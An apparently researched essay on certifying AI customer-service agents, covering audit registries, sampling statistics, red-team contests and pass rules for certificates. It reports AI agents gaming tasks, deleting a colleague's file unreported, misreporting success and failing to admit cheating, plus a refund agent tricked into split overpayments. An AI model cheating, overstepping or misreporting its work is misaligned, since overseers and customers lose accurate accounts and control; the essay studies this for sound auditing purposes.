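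Publishing all of this is seriously risky because the agent is already dealing with customers. A note that it will pay $340 in two halves would amount to instructions for fraud, and even reporting only that it failed the refund limit would give fraudsters a useful hint. The certifier could give the shop a short fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to block the fault before the failure appears in the registry. This period needs a firm end date, or the shop could keep the failure out of the registry by never fixing it. After that, the certifier could share the test conversations only with buyers who agree to keep them confidential. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for checking the security of cloud services, proposed a similar split in January 2026 for applications it turns down. It would explain every refusal in a summary that government agencies might be able to read but the public generally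 could not.

### What existing registries show

The existing registry closest to this is the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR. On 30 June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies already in the registry could add a trustmark to their entries if they held an AIUC-1 certificate. Companies have to request the mark, so a buyer who doesn't see one can't tell whether the company has no certificate or never asked for it to be shown.

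The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* (2025) is the AIUC-1 entry for a company that sells customer-service agents. It contains the company's name, a few lines of marketing copy, the version of the standard (AIUC-1 v1.0) and the date the entry was "created or renewed", 22 July 2025. It has no agent version, scope, expiry date or results for individual requirements. A 12-month certificate issued on that date would have expired in July 2026 unless Ada renewed it, and a buyer can't tell from the entry whether Ada did.

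The entry also doesn't make clear what holds the certificate. The alliance describes AIUC-1 there as a check on "a specific AI system or product", but the marketing copy refers to Ada's agents in the plural. The trustmark announcement is also unclear, because Jim Reavis, the alliance's chief executive, presented the mark as a way for companies to identify partners, and a partner with one certified agent may sell several others that aren't certified.

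FedRAMP shows much more about the stages before and after certification. Its Marketplace, the public list of cloud services that agencies consult, long used three designations. A service was FedRAMP Ready if an outside assessor had vouched for its security capabilities and the programme had accepted the assessor's report, which indicated a "higher likelihood" of certification. It was In Process while the provider was actively working towards certification, and Certified once it was certified. According to FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*, the programme stopped taking new submissions for Ready after 28 July 2026. Since 6 July, providers have been able to appear much earlier, while they are still preparing, at a stage called Initial Implementation.

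One of these early entries in the FedRAMP Marketplace lists the phase as "Initial Implementation" and the status as "Agency Auth In Process". It shows zero authorisations, an "Unknown" certification class, and "N/A" for the date of certification. A careful reader can work out that the service isn't certified, but not how many security requirements it meets or which ones it has failed.

Buyers can see more about a service in FedRAMP's redesigned Marketplace once it is certified. A service that is still certified but has findings to address is labeled "FedRAMP Certified (In Remediation)". A separate notice appears if the provider is working under a corrective action plan, so buyers can see whether the certificate is still valid. Each service also has a dated history and a list of the outside services it depends on, showing which are certified. A registry for agents could use a similar list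 to show whether anyone had assessed the rented model. But FedRAMP has removed the dates of annual assessments, which makes it harder to judge how old the evidence is.

The registry for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data inside other products, is the most useful example for deciding how to list old certificates. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* describes the programme behind it, which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Independent laboratories test each module, and the programme reviews their reports and validates the modules that pass. It has validated more than 5,000 modules, of which over 1,000 are active. US federal agencies must treat encryption from an unvalidated module as no protection, so a module's status in the registry matters a great deal to its vendor.

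A validated module stays on the active list for five years, or two if its validation is interim, and then becomes historical. Historical status isn't a finding against the module. According to NIST's *Validated Modules*, it means that the certificate is more than five years old or that the programme's rules have changed. Agencies can keep using a historical module in existing systems but should not put it into new ones. Modules validated under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, were due to become historical after 21 September 2026 even if nothing about them had changed. Revocation is much worse, because the vendor may no longer cite the validation. If somebody reports that a module does not comply, the laboratory that tested it reviews the report, and NIST may remove the certificate from the active list and investigate the laboratory's methods.

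A registry for agents needs the same distinction. If a standard is revised quarterly, as AIUC-1 is, an agent certified a year ago may never have undergone the newest tests. "Historical" would be a fair label for that agent, but an agent that leaked customers' data and lost its certificate should carry a much harsher one.

Each validated entry also states the module's version and, where relevant, the environment in which it was validated. NIST advises buyers to compare these details with the vendor's information. If the two disagree, the vendor isn't offering a validated product. NIST also warns that vendors write their own module descriptions, which nobody has verified. The same warning would be useful beside the marketing copy in Ada's entry.

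NIST publishes less detail about modules that are still awaiting validation. Its *Modules In Process List* of 23 November 2026 gives each module's status and the date it reached that status. The status often shows who has to act next. For example, "Comment Resolution - Lab" means that the laboratory must answer the reviewers' comments. But Google's BoringCrypto appears four times, with four different dates and no version number, so a company that used BoringCrypto could not tell which entry applied to its copy.

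All three registries show how far a system has progressed through assessment, and FedRAMP and the cryptographic programme include dates. None of them shows which requirements a system has failed while its assessment is still under way, which is what the sportswear chain most needs to know.

### Would vendors publish their failures anyway?

Economists have a standard argument, called *unravelling*, that nobody needs to force vendors to publish bad results. Suppose five vendors have had agents audited against the 40 requirements, and the agents passed 40, 35, 30, 25 and 20 of them. Each vendor can publish its result or stay silent, but cannot lie. If all five stay silent, buyers assume that each agent passed 30, the average.

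The vendors with results of 40 and 35 gain by publishing. Buyers then know that the other three results average 25, so the vendor with 30 publishes too. The remaining two average 22.5, which gives the vendor with 25 a reason to publish. Only the vendor with 20 stays silent, so buyers can infer its result.

This works only if publishing costs little, buyers notice which vendors publish nothing, and they know that an audit took place. Buyers of AI agents usually don't know whether a vendor was audited. Suppose that, of 100 vendors of refund agents, 15 have a certificate, five failed an audit in private and 80 never applied. A buyer who sees no certificate has little reason for suspicion, since only five of the 85 vendors without one, or about 6 per cent, have failed. If the certifier listed every applicant from the day the audit began, buyers would see that the five had been audited without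 a published result, and would start to ask why.

Vendors seem willing to publish their progress. NIST's *Modules In Process* explains that vendors can choose, together with their laboratory, whether to appear on the cryptographic programme's lists before validation. NIST also publishes how many modules it leaves off the lists. In late November 2026, it named 225 of the 226 modules under test and 174 of the 183 in process. However, a vendor risks little by being named, because the lists don't show failed requirements. At worst, a reader may notice that a module has been stuck for months.

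In January 2026, FedRAMP proposed that providers publish general prices in its Marketplace. FedRAMP (2026) reported that almost all the government agencies that commented strongly welcomed the idea, while almost all the industry commenters raised concerns. It dropped the proposal. This suggests that vendors won't willingly publish everything buyers want to see, and they would probably resist publishing audit failures more than they resisted publishing prices.

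A certifier that depends on applicants' fees has its own reason to keep failures private. In an invented example, a certificate would bring a vendor $100,000 in extra profit, and the audit costs $20,000. If failures stay private, applying is worthwhile for a vendor with more than a 20 per cent chance of passing. If a public failure would cost the vendor $150,000 in lost sales, the break-even chance rises to 68 per cent. A vendor with a 50 per cent chance would then not apply, and the certifier would lose the fee.

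This is partly good for buyers, because fewer vendors would submit weak agents in the hope of getting lucky. But a vendor that doesn't apply also misses an audit that might have found its agent's faults, and it may keep selling the agent anyway. How much a public failure costs the vendor depends on what else the registry entry shows. If buyers could also see that the vendor had repaired the fault within ten days, the failure might cost it only $20,000, and applying would be worthwhile with a one-in-three chance of passing. A registry that publishes failures should therefore publish repairs just as prominently and state clearly whether anyone has re-tested them.

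The certifier could also give an agent that fails full certification a pass at a lower level. GovRAMP, an American programme for cloud services used by state and local governments, has several such levels. In its *Authorized Product List*, "Core" means a product has 60 basic security controls in place. "Provisionally Authorized" means a product meets the requirements for full authorisation but connects to another technology that isn't authorised. The provisional label would suit an agent that had passed all its own tests but ran on a model that nobody had assessed.

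A lower level can also hide the most important failure. If the shoe shop's certifier offered a "Core" certificate that covered 25 of the 40 requirements but not the refund limit, the refund agent could get one immediately, and the sportswear chain would see a certificate instead of the failure. Lower levels are useful only if the certifier lists what each one leaves out and keeps any known failures in the registry entry.

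### When "in progress" becomes an endorsement

The main objection to listing uncertified agents is that vendors will use the listing to sell them. Existing programmes openly acknowledge this use. NIST's *IUT List* describes the list of modules under test as "a marketing service for vendors", and NIST does not have detailed information about the modules on it. FedRAMP's *Marketplace Listing* (2026) advises providers to treat progress updates as a "marketing and customer experience challenge" rather than a compliance one.

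FedRAMP still had a sensible reason to list services early, because an official entry gives agencies somewhere to check a company's progress. FedRAMP observed in its January proposal that every month companies announce "with great fanfare" that they will seek certification, and then little more is heard. Agencies often ask the programme about a company's progress and learn that the company never told FedRAMP about its plans.

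However, the information they find there is mostly the provider's own account. The provider sets the goals, measures its progress against them and publishes the result on its own website at least once a quarter. Under the same rule, the shoe shop could set a goal of rewriting its refund policy, report that it had met the goal, and never mention split refunds. A partial audit status avoids this problem because an independent party decides each result.

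Nobody seems to have measured how often buyers mistake "in progress" for approval. Paley (2017), in *CMVP Action to Deter Misuse of 'In Process' Status*, welcomed new limits on the cryptographic lists as a way to make vendors finish their validations. But Paley was writing on the blog of SafeLogic, which sells cryptographic modules and stood to gain if rivals could no longer use unfinished validations to win sales. The programme's decision to make rules against the misuse is better evidence that the problem is real.

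Those rules, set out in NIST's *2016-2014 Notices* (2016), were time limits. From July 2017, the programme would drop any module that had been under test for more than 18 months. From 2018, it would also drop any module it had not validated within two years, and the vendor would have to resubmit it and pay a new fee.

Judging by the current lists, no one seems to enforce such limits strictly. On 28 November 2026, the oldest entries among the modules under test dated from 8 March 2024, and about 60 of the 225 named modules had been listed for more than 18 months. *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a page on the security certificate tracking site sec-certs, shows that one Google module spent at least 1,177 days in process from June 2021, including 721 days in "Finalization", supposedly the last stage. NIST may have changed the policy since 2016 or made exceptions to it.

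The programme causes some delays itself. One module from the chipmaker SK hynix had been in "Pending Review", waiting for a free reviewer, since August 2025. Dropping it would punish the vendor for the programme's backlog. For agents, the certifier could pause the deadline whenever it has to take the next step, and show in the entry who is responsible for the delay. The shoe shop would then have six months to do its part of the audit, however long the certifier took to schedule a re-test.

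FedRAMP's time limit for listing uncertified services became looser between the proposal and the final rule. In January, FedRAMP proposed to remove a service for at least six months if the provider did not achieve certification within 12 months of the service's first listing. The final rule gives a provider two years just to show that it has scheduled an assessment. If it misses that deadline, FedRAMP removes the service only until the provider produces that evidence. An older rule was stricter about progress. Cordell reported in the news site FedScoop that officials would check each In Process service every four months and remove it if the provider had stopped pursuing authorisation.

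Plain labels would help more than long disclaimers. NIST warns that a place on its lists is no guarantee of validation, but a vendor can quote the listing in an advertisement and omit the warning. "Initial Implementation" is worse than "In Process", because a buyer could take it to mean that the first customers are already installing the product. "Ready" leaves unclear what the service is ready for. Vendors would find it much harder to advertise "Not certified: 1 failed, 6 not assessed". The certifier could also forbid vendors to quote the number of passes without the rest of that line, and end the audit of any vendor that did.

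Removal is the least satisfactory remedy if it means deleting the entry. If the shoe shop abandoned its audit and the certifier deleted the page, the shop would look like one that had never applied. It could try a more lenient certifier without anyone knowing about the first attempt. A closed entry would be fairer to buyers. It could read, "Audit ended 5 April 2027 without a certificate. Refund limit failed; fix not re-tested." The cryptographic programme already keeps historical and revoked certificates, and a certifier could do the same with unfinished audits for a couple of years. If the shop later passed with a new version of the agent, the certifier would link the two entries so that buyers could see both the original failure and the test the new version passed.

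## How much testing shows that an agent meets one requirement?

A registry entry records the result for each requirement in a word such as "passed", whether the certifier ran one test or 10,000. The number of tests matters because an agent can handle a request correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Before its repair, the shoe shop's agent paid too much in five of 200 conversations about large refunds. If 2.5 per cent was its true failure rate, a certifier that held only one such conversation would have had a 97.5 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong.

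### Counting clean runs

If an agent's true failure rate is p, each conversation avoids failure with probability 1 − p. If no conversation affects another, n of them all avoid failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The unrepaired agent has a 60 per cent chance of getting through 20 conversations without a failure and an 8 per cent chance of getting through 100.

The certifier doesn't know the failure rate p, but it can use a clean series of n runs to estimate an upper limit. By convention, the limit is the value of p at which a clean series would have a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n clean runs, the certifier can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

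Suppose the standard requires the agent to overpay in under 1 per cent of these conversations. The shortcut gives 300 clean runs and the exact formula gives 299. An agent that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 5.004 per cent chance of completing 298 conversations without a failure, just over the limit, and a 4.95 per cent chance of completing 299.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
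|---|---|
| 10 per cent or more | 29 |
| 5 per cent or more | 59 |
| 1 per cent or more | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent or more | 2,995 |
| 0.01 per cent or more | 29,956 |

One test run without a failure rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. Even if all 200 of the certifier's conversations had gone well, they would have supported no stronger claim than a failure rate under 1.5 per cent.

The 95 per cent describes the test rather than the agent. If a certifier ran the test on many agents that each fail 1 per cent of the time, just under 5 per cent of them would wrongly pass. False failures are much more common. An agent that fails 0.5 per cent of the time meets the requirement, but has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 conversations without a failure. A longer test that tolerates some failures is fairer. With 2,000 conversations and up to 12 failures allowed, false passes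 stay below 5 per cent and the 0.5 per cent agent passes 79 per cent of the time. But that takes almost seven times as many conversations for just one of 40 requirements, and the errors accumulate when an agent has to pass all of them.

### What the bound takes for granted

The arithmetic holds only if the certifier draws its test conversations at random from those the requirement is meant to cover. Suppose one customer in 1,000 tries to split a refund, and the agent overpays every one who does. A random sample of 299 real conversations would have a 74 per cent chance of containing no such customer. The agent would also meet a requirement of "under 1 per cent of conversations", because it overpays in only 0.1 per cent of them. The requirement has to specify which conversations the percentage refers to, for example "conversations in which a customer seeks more than $200".

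The runs must also be independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a formula from survey sampling to show how little extra auditors add when they tend to miss the same faults. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, then n auditors are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. The formula also applies to test runs. Suppose 300 conversations consist of 30 attacks, each in ten wordings, with a correlation of 0.5 between wordings. Each group of ten is then worth about 1.8 independent tests, and all 300 are worth about 55. If the agent passes them all, the result supports a failure rate below roughly 5.5 per cent, not the 1 per cent that 300 independent tests would support. This is a good reason to discount the thousands of simulations in an AIUC-1 audit, many of which are variants of one attack.

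The certifier also has to notice when the agent fails. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, says that human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting an agent that satisfies a task's checks while violating its intent. Efroni's remedy is to build shortcuts into the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. For refunds, the certifier could add up what the payment system paid on each order. If it relied instead on a judge that caught four in five failures, it would need 373 clean verdicts instead of 299. Adding more AI judges may help less than their number suggests. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a finding that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent ones.

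Developers' own safety claims also depend on how the tests are designed. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

### Attackers look for the worst case

Random trials estimate how an agent performs on average. A fraudster keeps trying until something works, so a failure rate that looks negligible for ordinary customers can give them a good chance of succeeding.

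Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the results of a large public contest of this kind. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security and safety, ran the contest from 16 to 27 November 2026. It paid prizes for breaking through the models' safeguards and did not tell participants which model they were attacking. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke through 157,308 times, or in 2.8 per cent of attempts. They broke through least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, in 0.3 per cent of attempts, and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, in 11.4 per cent.

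If every message had an independent 0.3 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have better-than-even odds after 231 messages and a 95 per cent chance after about 1,000. The average participant sent more than 1,200, though these were spread over several models. Against the model that was easiest to attack, six messages would give better-than-even odds.

Real attempts are not independent, and this probably helps the attacker. About a quarter of participants (1,179) broke through, and they did so 133 times each on average. This suggests skill, or a trick that kept working once found, more than luck. The average of 2.8 per cent therefore understates what the best attackers can do. It also doesn't predict results for the shoe shop, because the contest tested models and their safeguards, not a particular agent with a refund tool.

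Tricks can also spread among the shop's customers. Before anyone posts the split-refund trick on a forum, perhaps one customer in 10,000 stumbles on it. A week after the post, one in 50 might try it. The agent's failure rate then rises even though the agent hasn't changed, so a bound from last month's conversations no longer applies.

Even if the agent withstands every attack, the certifier can't derive a bound like 3/n, because there is no fixed population of attacks to sample from. It can instead report the effort that went into the attacks. An insurer would learn much more from "Two testers with experience of payment fraud spent 40 hours each, with the agent's instructions in front of them, and never got more than $200" than from "0 failures in 5,000 attacks". The length of the attempt matters because a safeguard that survives one message may not survive 50. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and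 Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakening under sustained pressure. Gray Swan also keeps its benchmark questions private so that they stay out of training data, and a certifier has the same reason to keep its probes private. The certifier still needs the random conversations, since most wrong refunds will probably come from ordinary customers with confusing requests.

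### "Never" and "in under 1 per cent of runs"

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

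All of these models, including the best, fail a requirement that an agent never cheats. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* similarly reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. GPT-6.2 Astra appears to meet a requirement to cheat in under 1 per cent of runs, but its measured rate of 0.8 per cent isn't enough to establish that. Showing that a true rate of 0.8 per cent is below 1 per cent would take several thousand independent runs, and Gray Swan's margins of error are much wider than the 0.2-point gap. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, according to Faisal.

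The 0.8 per cent is also a mean over 25 scenarios. A model could reach it by cheating in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A buyer whose own use resembled that one scenario would care about the 20 per cent.

The refund agent overpaid five times in its original 200 runs. The standard says that no order may get more than $200 without approval, so the first overpayment was enough to show that the agent didn't meet it. If the standard had allowed overpayments in under 1 per cent of attempts, even all five would not quite have been enough. An agent that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time has a 5.2 per cent chance of five or more failures in 200 runs, slightly above the conventional 5 per cent limit.

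The right wording depends on the requirement. At a failure rate of 0.8 per cent, a shop that handles 5,000 of these conversations a month would have 40 failures. It could tolerate 40 clumsy answers about delivery times, but not 40 leaked home addresses. However, sampling can't show that an agent meets a requirement that says "never", because even a series of tests with no failures leaves some failure rate above zero possible. A standard should say "never" only where something other than the model's good behaviour can enforce it.

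### Requirements that conversations can't settle

The refund limit is such a case once the shop has repaired its payment tool. The tool is ordinary software, which normally gives the same answer to the same input. An auditor can read the code, check that all refunds go through it, and try the awkward cases: a payment of exactly $200, one of $200.01, two of $170, and two sent at the same moment. A few such tests can support "no more than $200 per order" better than 299 conversations with the agent, because the limit holds even if a customer fools the model.

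Testing is the right method for behaviour that depends on the model's judgement, such as whether the agent invents a returns policy or refuses a customer who is entitled to a refund. To check whether a named employee corrects wrong payments, the auditor needs the written procedure and some evidence that the employee follows it. To check whether staff approved every large refund in November, the auditor needs that month's records.

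The agent's own account of November isn't enough evidence. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found serious misreporting of success in around 2 per cent of them. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it couldn't convert. Asking the agent afterwards may not help either, because models in AISI's cybersecurity tests often failed to admit that they had cheated, according to *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026).

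### When a record can support a claim

A good registry entry would draw on Zhao's four elements of a checkable claim. Zhao also sets three conditions that records must meet before they can support a claim about an agent's actions.

One problem is that the records may not include everything the agent did. If the agent made 60 large refunds in November, all approved, its log would look the same as if it had also paid a 61st without approval and not logged it. Zhao proves that no sound rule can support a claim from records that would look the same if a violation had occurred. The payment processor's records solve this problem only if they must include every refund and neither the agent nor its operator can alter them.

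The approval must also cover the details that matter. In Zhao's email example, the agent sends a document to a press address after its chat window shows that a user clicked "confirm". The agent's own interface wrote that entry, and the separate server that issues permissions has no entry for that recipient and attachment, so the email violates the firm's policy. At the shoe shop, the approval should name the order and the amount. Otherwise, a manager's consent to $210 might pass for consent to $2,100. Zhao allows one approval to cover a defined batch, partly because people who have to confirm every action may start to trust the machine and stop reading.

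A digital signature shows that nobody has changed a log's entries, but not that the log is complete. Zhao cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own software. A tamper-evident chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. Ghanem and Al-Bander discuss observations that stop early. A signed copy of a web page cut short by the reader's size limit is genuine evidence, but only about the first part of the page. They want each important record to state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what it left out and why. A test transcript that ends before the refund tool responds needs the same note, or someone could count it as a clean run.

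Zhao's proofs assume that the outside record-keeper is accurate, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real audit. Operators will also have to limit access and storage for a second record of customers' transactions. But the logic doesn't depend on how well the method works in practice, and it explains why "undecidable" must be a possible result. Otherwise, an auditor would have to count a missing log as a failure or a pass, and a pass would reward the shop for losing records. When the result is "undecidable", the certifier can withhold a pass on that requirement, report the lost log as a separate fault, and name the record that would have settled the question.

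Tests can be undecidable too. After 150 clean conversations, the refund agent's failure rate is probably below 2 per cent, but it may or may not be under 1 per cent. The certifier can settle that by running another 149 conversations. If the November log is gone, though, more work won't recover it. The shop can only keep better records in December and ask the auditor to check that month instead.

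## Why might a certificate require passing every requirement?

When the refund agent's audit ends, the certifier must turn 40 results into one decision. Under an *all-or-nothing rule*, a single failure blocks the certificate. Under a *weighted-score rule*, the certifier scores the agent in each area, takes an average that counts some areas more than others, and certifies the agent if the average is high enough. Strength in one area can therefore make up for weakness in another.

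Suppose an agent scores 100 in five of AIUC-1's six domains and 40 in security, and the pass mark is 80. If the certificate depends on the average across equally weighted domains, the agent passes with 90. It would pass with 83 even if it scored zero in security. A rule requiring at least 80 in every domain would refuse it in both cases. To fail the agent that scored 40 while still using an average, the scheme would have to give security more than a third of the total weight, which would make it easier to pass with a very low score in another domain.

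### Averages with conditions attached

Mixed rules are meant to keep the flexibility of an average without letting a high score in one area hide a failure in another. A scheme can set a minimum score for every area. It can award tiers, such as bronze and gold, with higher thresholds for the higher tiers. Or it can have a core that every agent must pass, plus optional extras, which is roughly how AIUC-1 divides its controls.

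Minimum scores on each dimension can make a weighted total redundant. Future Proof Intelligence's *European AI Agent Certification Standard* (2026) scores agents from 0 to 10 on seven weighted dimensions and converts the total to a mark out of 100. In version 2.0, from April, the "Certified" tier needs a mark of 35 and at least 4 on every dimension. "Advanced" needs 55 and at least 6, and "Elite" needs 75 and at least 8. But an agent with at least 6 on every dimension has a mark of at least 60, whatever the weights, so it always clears 55. The minimum scores for the other two tiers also guarantee the required mark. If assessors enforce the minimums, the weights never affect which tier an agent gets, and each tier is in effect an all-or-nothing rule.

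The standard also has a softer rule, under which an agent that misses a floor drops only one tier. Read literally, this means that an agent with a zero for trust and safety and a 10 for everything else, for a mark of 82, would fall only from Elite to Advanced. The publisher, Future Proof Intelligence, seems to have lost track of its own rules in its first worked example, which rates a customer-service chatbot Advanced although one of its scores is a 5.

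AATCS's *The SOC 2 for AI Agents* promises that a high score in one area cannot compensate for a failure in another, but its Bronze grade requires only an average of 3 out of 5 and no score below 2. An agent that scores 2 for security and 4 for everything else meets both requirements, even though the scheme's scale defines a 2 as needing repairs before certification.

Some professional exams use a simpler mixed rule, which sets a pass mark and lists a few errors that fail a candidate whatever the score. *The Storm Within* (2025) describes a Norwegian nursing exam in which students need 60 per cent at each practical station but fail automatically if they endanger a patient, for example by giving an injection without checking who the patient is. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* (2023) covers a Nigerian training course for fitting contraceptive devices, which requires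 80 per cent of the ordinary steps and all of the critical ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment* (2017) calls such items "domain critical". Under this kind of rule, the refund agent would fail if it broke its spending limit, while a clumsy answer about delivery times would only lower its score.

### Four arguments for strictness

An attacker chooses where to attack. A fraudster who knows about split refunds doesn't care how well the agent protects addresses, so the shop can learn very little from the agent's average score about how much it could lose. This is a good reason to be strict about outcomes, but a weaker reason to be strict about every safeguard. If a customer talks the repaired refund agent out of following its instructions on split refunds, the payment tool still blocks the payment. If both safeguards were mandatory, an agent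 that nobody can cheat would fail certification. Passing every requirement also doesn't guarantee that an agent has no gaps, because attackers aren't limited to the certifier's list.

A certificate might require passing every requirement because good performance in one area often doesn't help people harmed by failures in another. For example, a shop's excellent refund records don't help a customer whose home address has leaked. Onishi (2018), who studied a Japanese exam for family doctors, gives patient safety as a reason to make candidates pass each part separately. The argument fails when several requirements measure nearly the same thing. If a standard had five requirements on the accuracy of answers about deliveries, returns, sizes, prices and opening hours, good results on four could sensibly offset a slightly poor result on the fifth, which might just be bad luck.

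A strict certificate is also easier to interpret. If a scheme certified any agent that passed at least 36 of 40 equally weighted requirements, an agent could qualify with any of 102,091 combinations of passes and failures, compared with only one under the strict rule. This matters most when the certificate triggers something automatically. Under Zhang and Xu's proposal, for example, the certificate determines whether a platform may shut an agent out, so the platform needs a yes or a no. An average with a threshold would also provide one, but the platform wouldn't know which protections it could count on.

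The last argument is that vendors cannot bargain with a certifier that has no discretion. Under a weighted score, a vendor can ask for a few more points for governance to cover a gap in security, and a friendly auditor can find them without writing anything plainly false. Under the strict rule, the auditor would have to record a failure as a pass, which is harder to do and much harder to explain later. However, the strict rule also concentrates the pressure, because a vendor with 39 passes could lose the certificate over one finding and will dispute it as hard as it can. The vendor can also go to another certifier. In the model of credit ratings in *Competition in Certification Markets* (Fazeli, 2019), the leading agency adopts a high standard and its competitor a minimal one.

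### What strictness costs a sound agent

Any check can give the wrong result. Suppose a standard has 65 mandatory controls, about as many as AIUC-1, and an agent satisfies all of them. If each check has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly failing the agent, and the mistakes are independent, the agent passes all 65 with probability 0.99^65, or 52 per cent. The certifier would refuse nearly half of the agents that meet the standard. If the chance of a mistake were 0.1 per cent, 94 per cent of them would pass.

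| Chance that a sound agent passes one control | Passes all 10 | Passes all 40 | Passes all 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 60 per cent | 13 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 67 per cent | 52 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent | 96 per cent | 94 per cent |

For requirements that depend on the model's behaviour, a 99 per cent chance of passing each one is optimistic. Even on the longer test of 2,000 conversations, an agent that fails half as often as the standard allows has only a 79 per cent chance of passing. If ten requirements each had a test like this, it would pass all ten only 9 per cent of the time. To have a 99 per cent chance of passing one of them, it would need a true failure rate of about 0.3 per cent, where the standard allows 1 per cent. Under the strict rule, an agent therefore needs to be much better than the standard describes to be likely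 to pass. Some buyers may welcome that, but if the people who write the standard want a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, they should state that limit explicitly.

The 52 per cent figure holds only if the mistakes are independent. If they all had one cause, such as a broken test account that made every check fail, the agent would pass everything 99 per cent of the time. If the 65 controls fell into 13 groups of five, and the checks in each group always went wrong together, the figure would be 88 per cent. At the other extreme, if no audit ever contained more than one mistake, only 35 per cent of sound agents would pass. Real audits probably lie between independence and the grouped case, since one misread log or one unreliable AI judge can make several results wrong. A certifier could find out by auditing a few agents twice and counting how often the two sets of failures overlap.

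Repeating any check that an agent fails makes a sound agent more likely to pass, but it does the same for an unsound one. With one repeat, a sound agent wrongly fails each control once in 10,000 times instead of once in 100, and its chance of passing all 65 rises from 52 to 99.4 per cent. But if each test misses a real fault 5 per cent of the time, an agent with one fault now passes almost 10 per cent of the time.

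How to balance the two errors depends on whom each one harms. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, note that an exam board knows it has misjudged some candidates near the pass mark but can never tell which ones. They point out that an unqualified doctor may kill someone, while failing a qualified one reduces the number of doctors available to the public. Wrongly failing an agent should usually do less harm, because a certifier can rerun a few hundred conversations within days, whereas a doctor may wait months for the next exam. That favours a strict rule, provided the certifier is willing to do the extra work.

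### Evidence from professional examinations

Examiners have studied how to combine written papers, practical tests and other evidence into one decision about a human candidate. They call the all-or-nothing rule *conjunctive* and the weighted-score rule *compensatory*.

Onishi applied both rules to the results of 251 candidates who took the Japanese exam between 2015 and 2017. The exam has four parts: a clinical encounter with an actor who plays the patient, a rating of communication from the same encounter, a multiple-choice paper, and a portfolio of case reports. The failure rate would be 18.7 per cent if candidates had to pass all four parts and 4.8 per cent if their scores were averaged. These rates are simulated because the exam board doesn't publish its pass marks in detail.

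The strict rule also scored far lower on reliability, at 0.33 against 0.86 for the average, where 1 is perfect. An average can cancel out a lucky result in one part with an unlucky one in another, but under the strict rule one unlucky result is enough to fail a candidate. Chance had considerable influence here, since three of the four parts had reliabilities of only 0.54 to 0.69. But the gap between 0.33 and 0.86 overstates the difference, because 0.33 measures the consistency of pass-fail decisions after a correction for chance, while 0.86 measures the reliability of a score. It is easier to rank candidates consistently than to put each of them on the same side of a pass mark every time.

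Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, examined how often the strict rule misjudges students. They studied 147 medical students at Heidelberg who had to pass two written papers and a practical exam, and used a statistical model to estimate how many truly met the minimum in all three. In a class of 1,000 such students, about 23 would not. Under the rule, 19 of them would fail, but so would 34 students who were good enough, which means only 36 per cent of the fails would be deserved.

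The share of mistaken failures was high mainly because nearly all the students were competent. If half of them had been unqualified and the exam equally accurate, about 96 per cent of the failures would have been correct. A certifier of AI agents probably sees a larger share of weak candidates than a German medical school does in its final exams, so one failed requirement should be more reliable evidence that an agent is unfit. That evidence will become less reliable as agents improve.

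Heidelberg also lets students retake each part twice. Möltner and colleagues estimate that 12 of the 23 unqualified students would eventually pass if they learned nothing between attempts, while the number of qualified students who failed for good would drop from 34 to two. They suggest a different second exam, with questions chosen to separate borderline candidates. A certifier could similarly give an agent that failed a test of 299 conversations a second test of 2,000 new ones, rather than another 299 that it might pass by luck.

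Whether the parts test one skill or several matters as much as the number of retakes. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* (2024) reports on 13 trainee surgeons who performed simulated operations at eight stations. Nine passed on their overall mark, including all seven senior trainees. Only one trainee passed all eight stations, so requiring a pass at every station would have failed at least six of the seniors. The group is tiny, but it is hard to believe that failing them would have been right. All the stations tested the ability to operate, so a poor performance at one is weak evidence against a surgeon who did well at the other seven.

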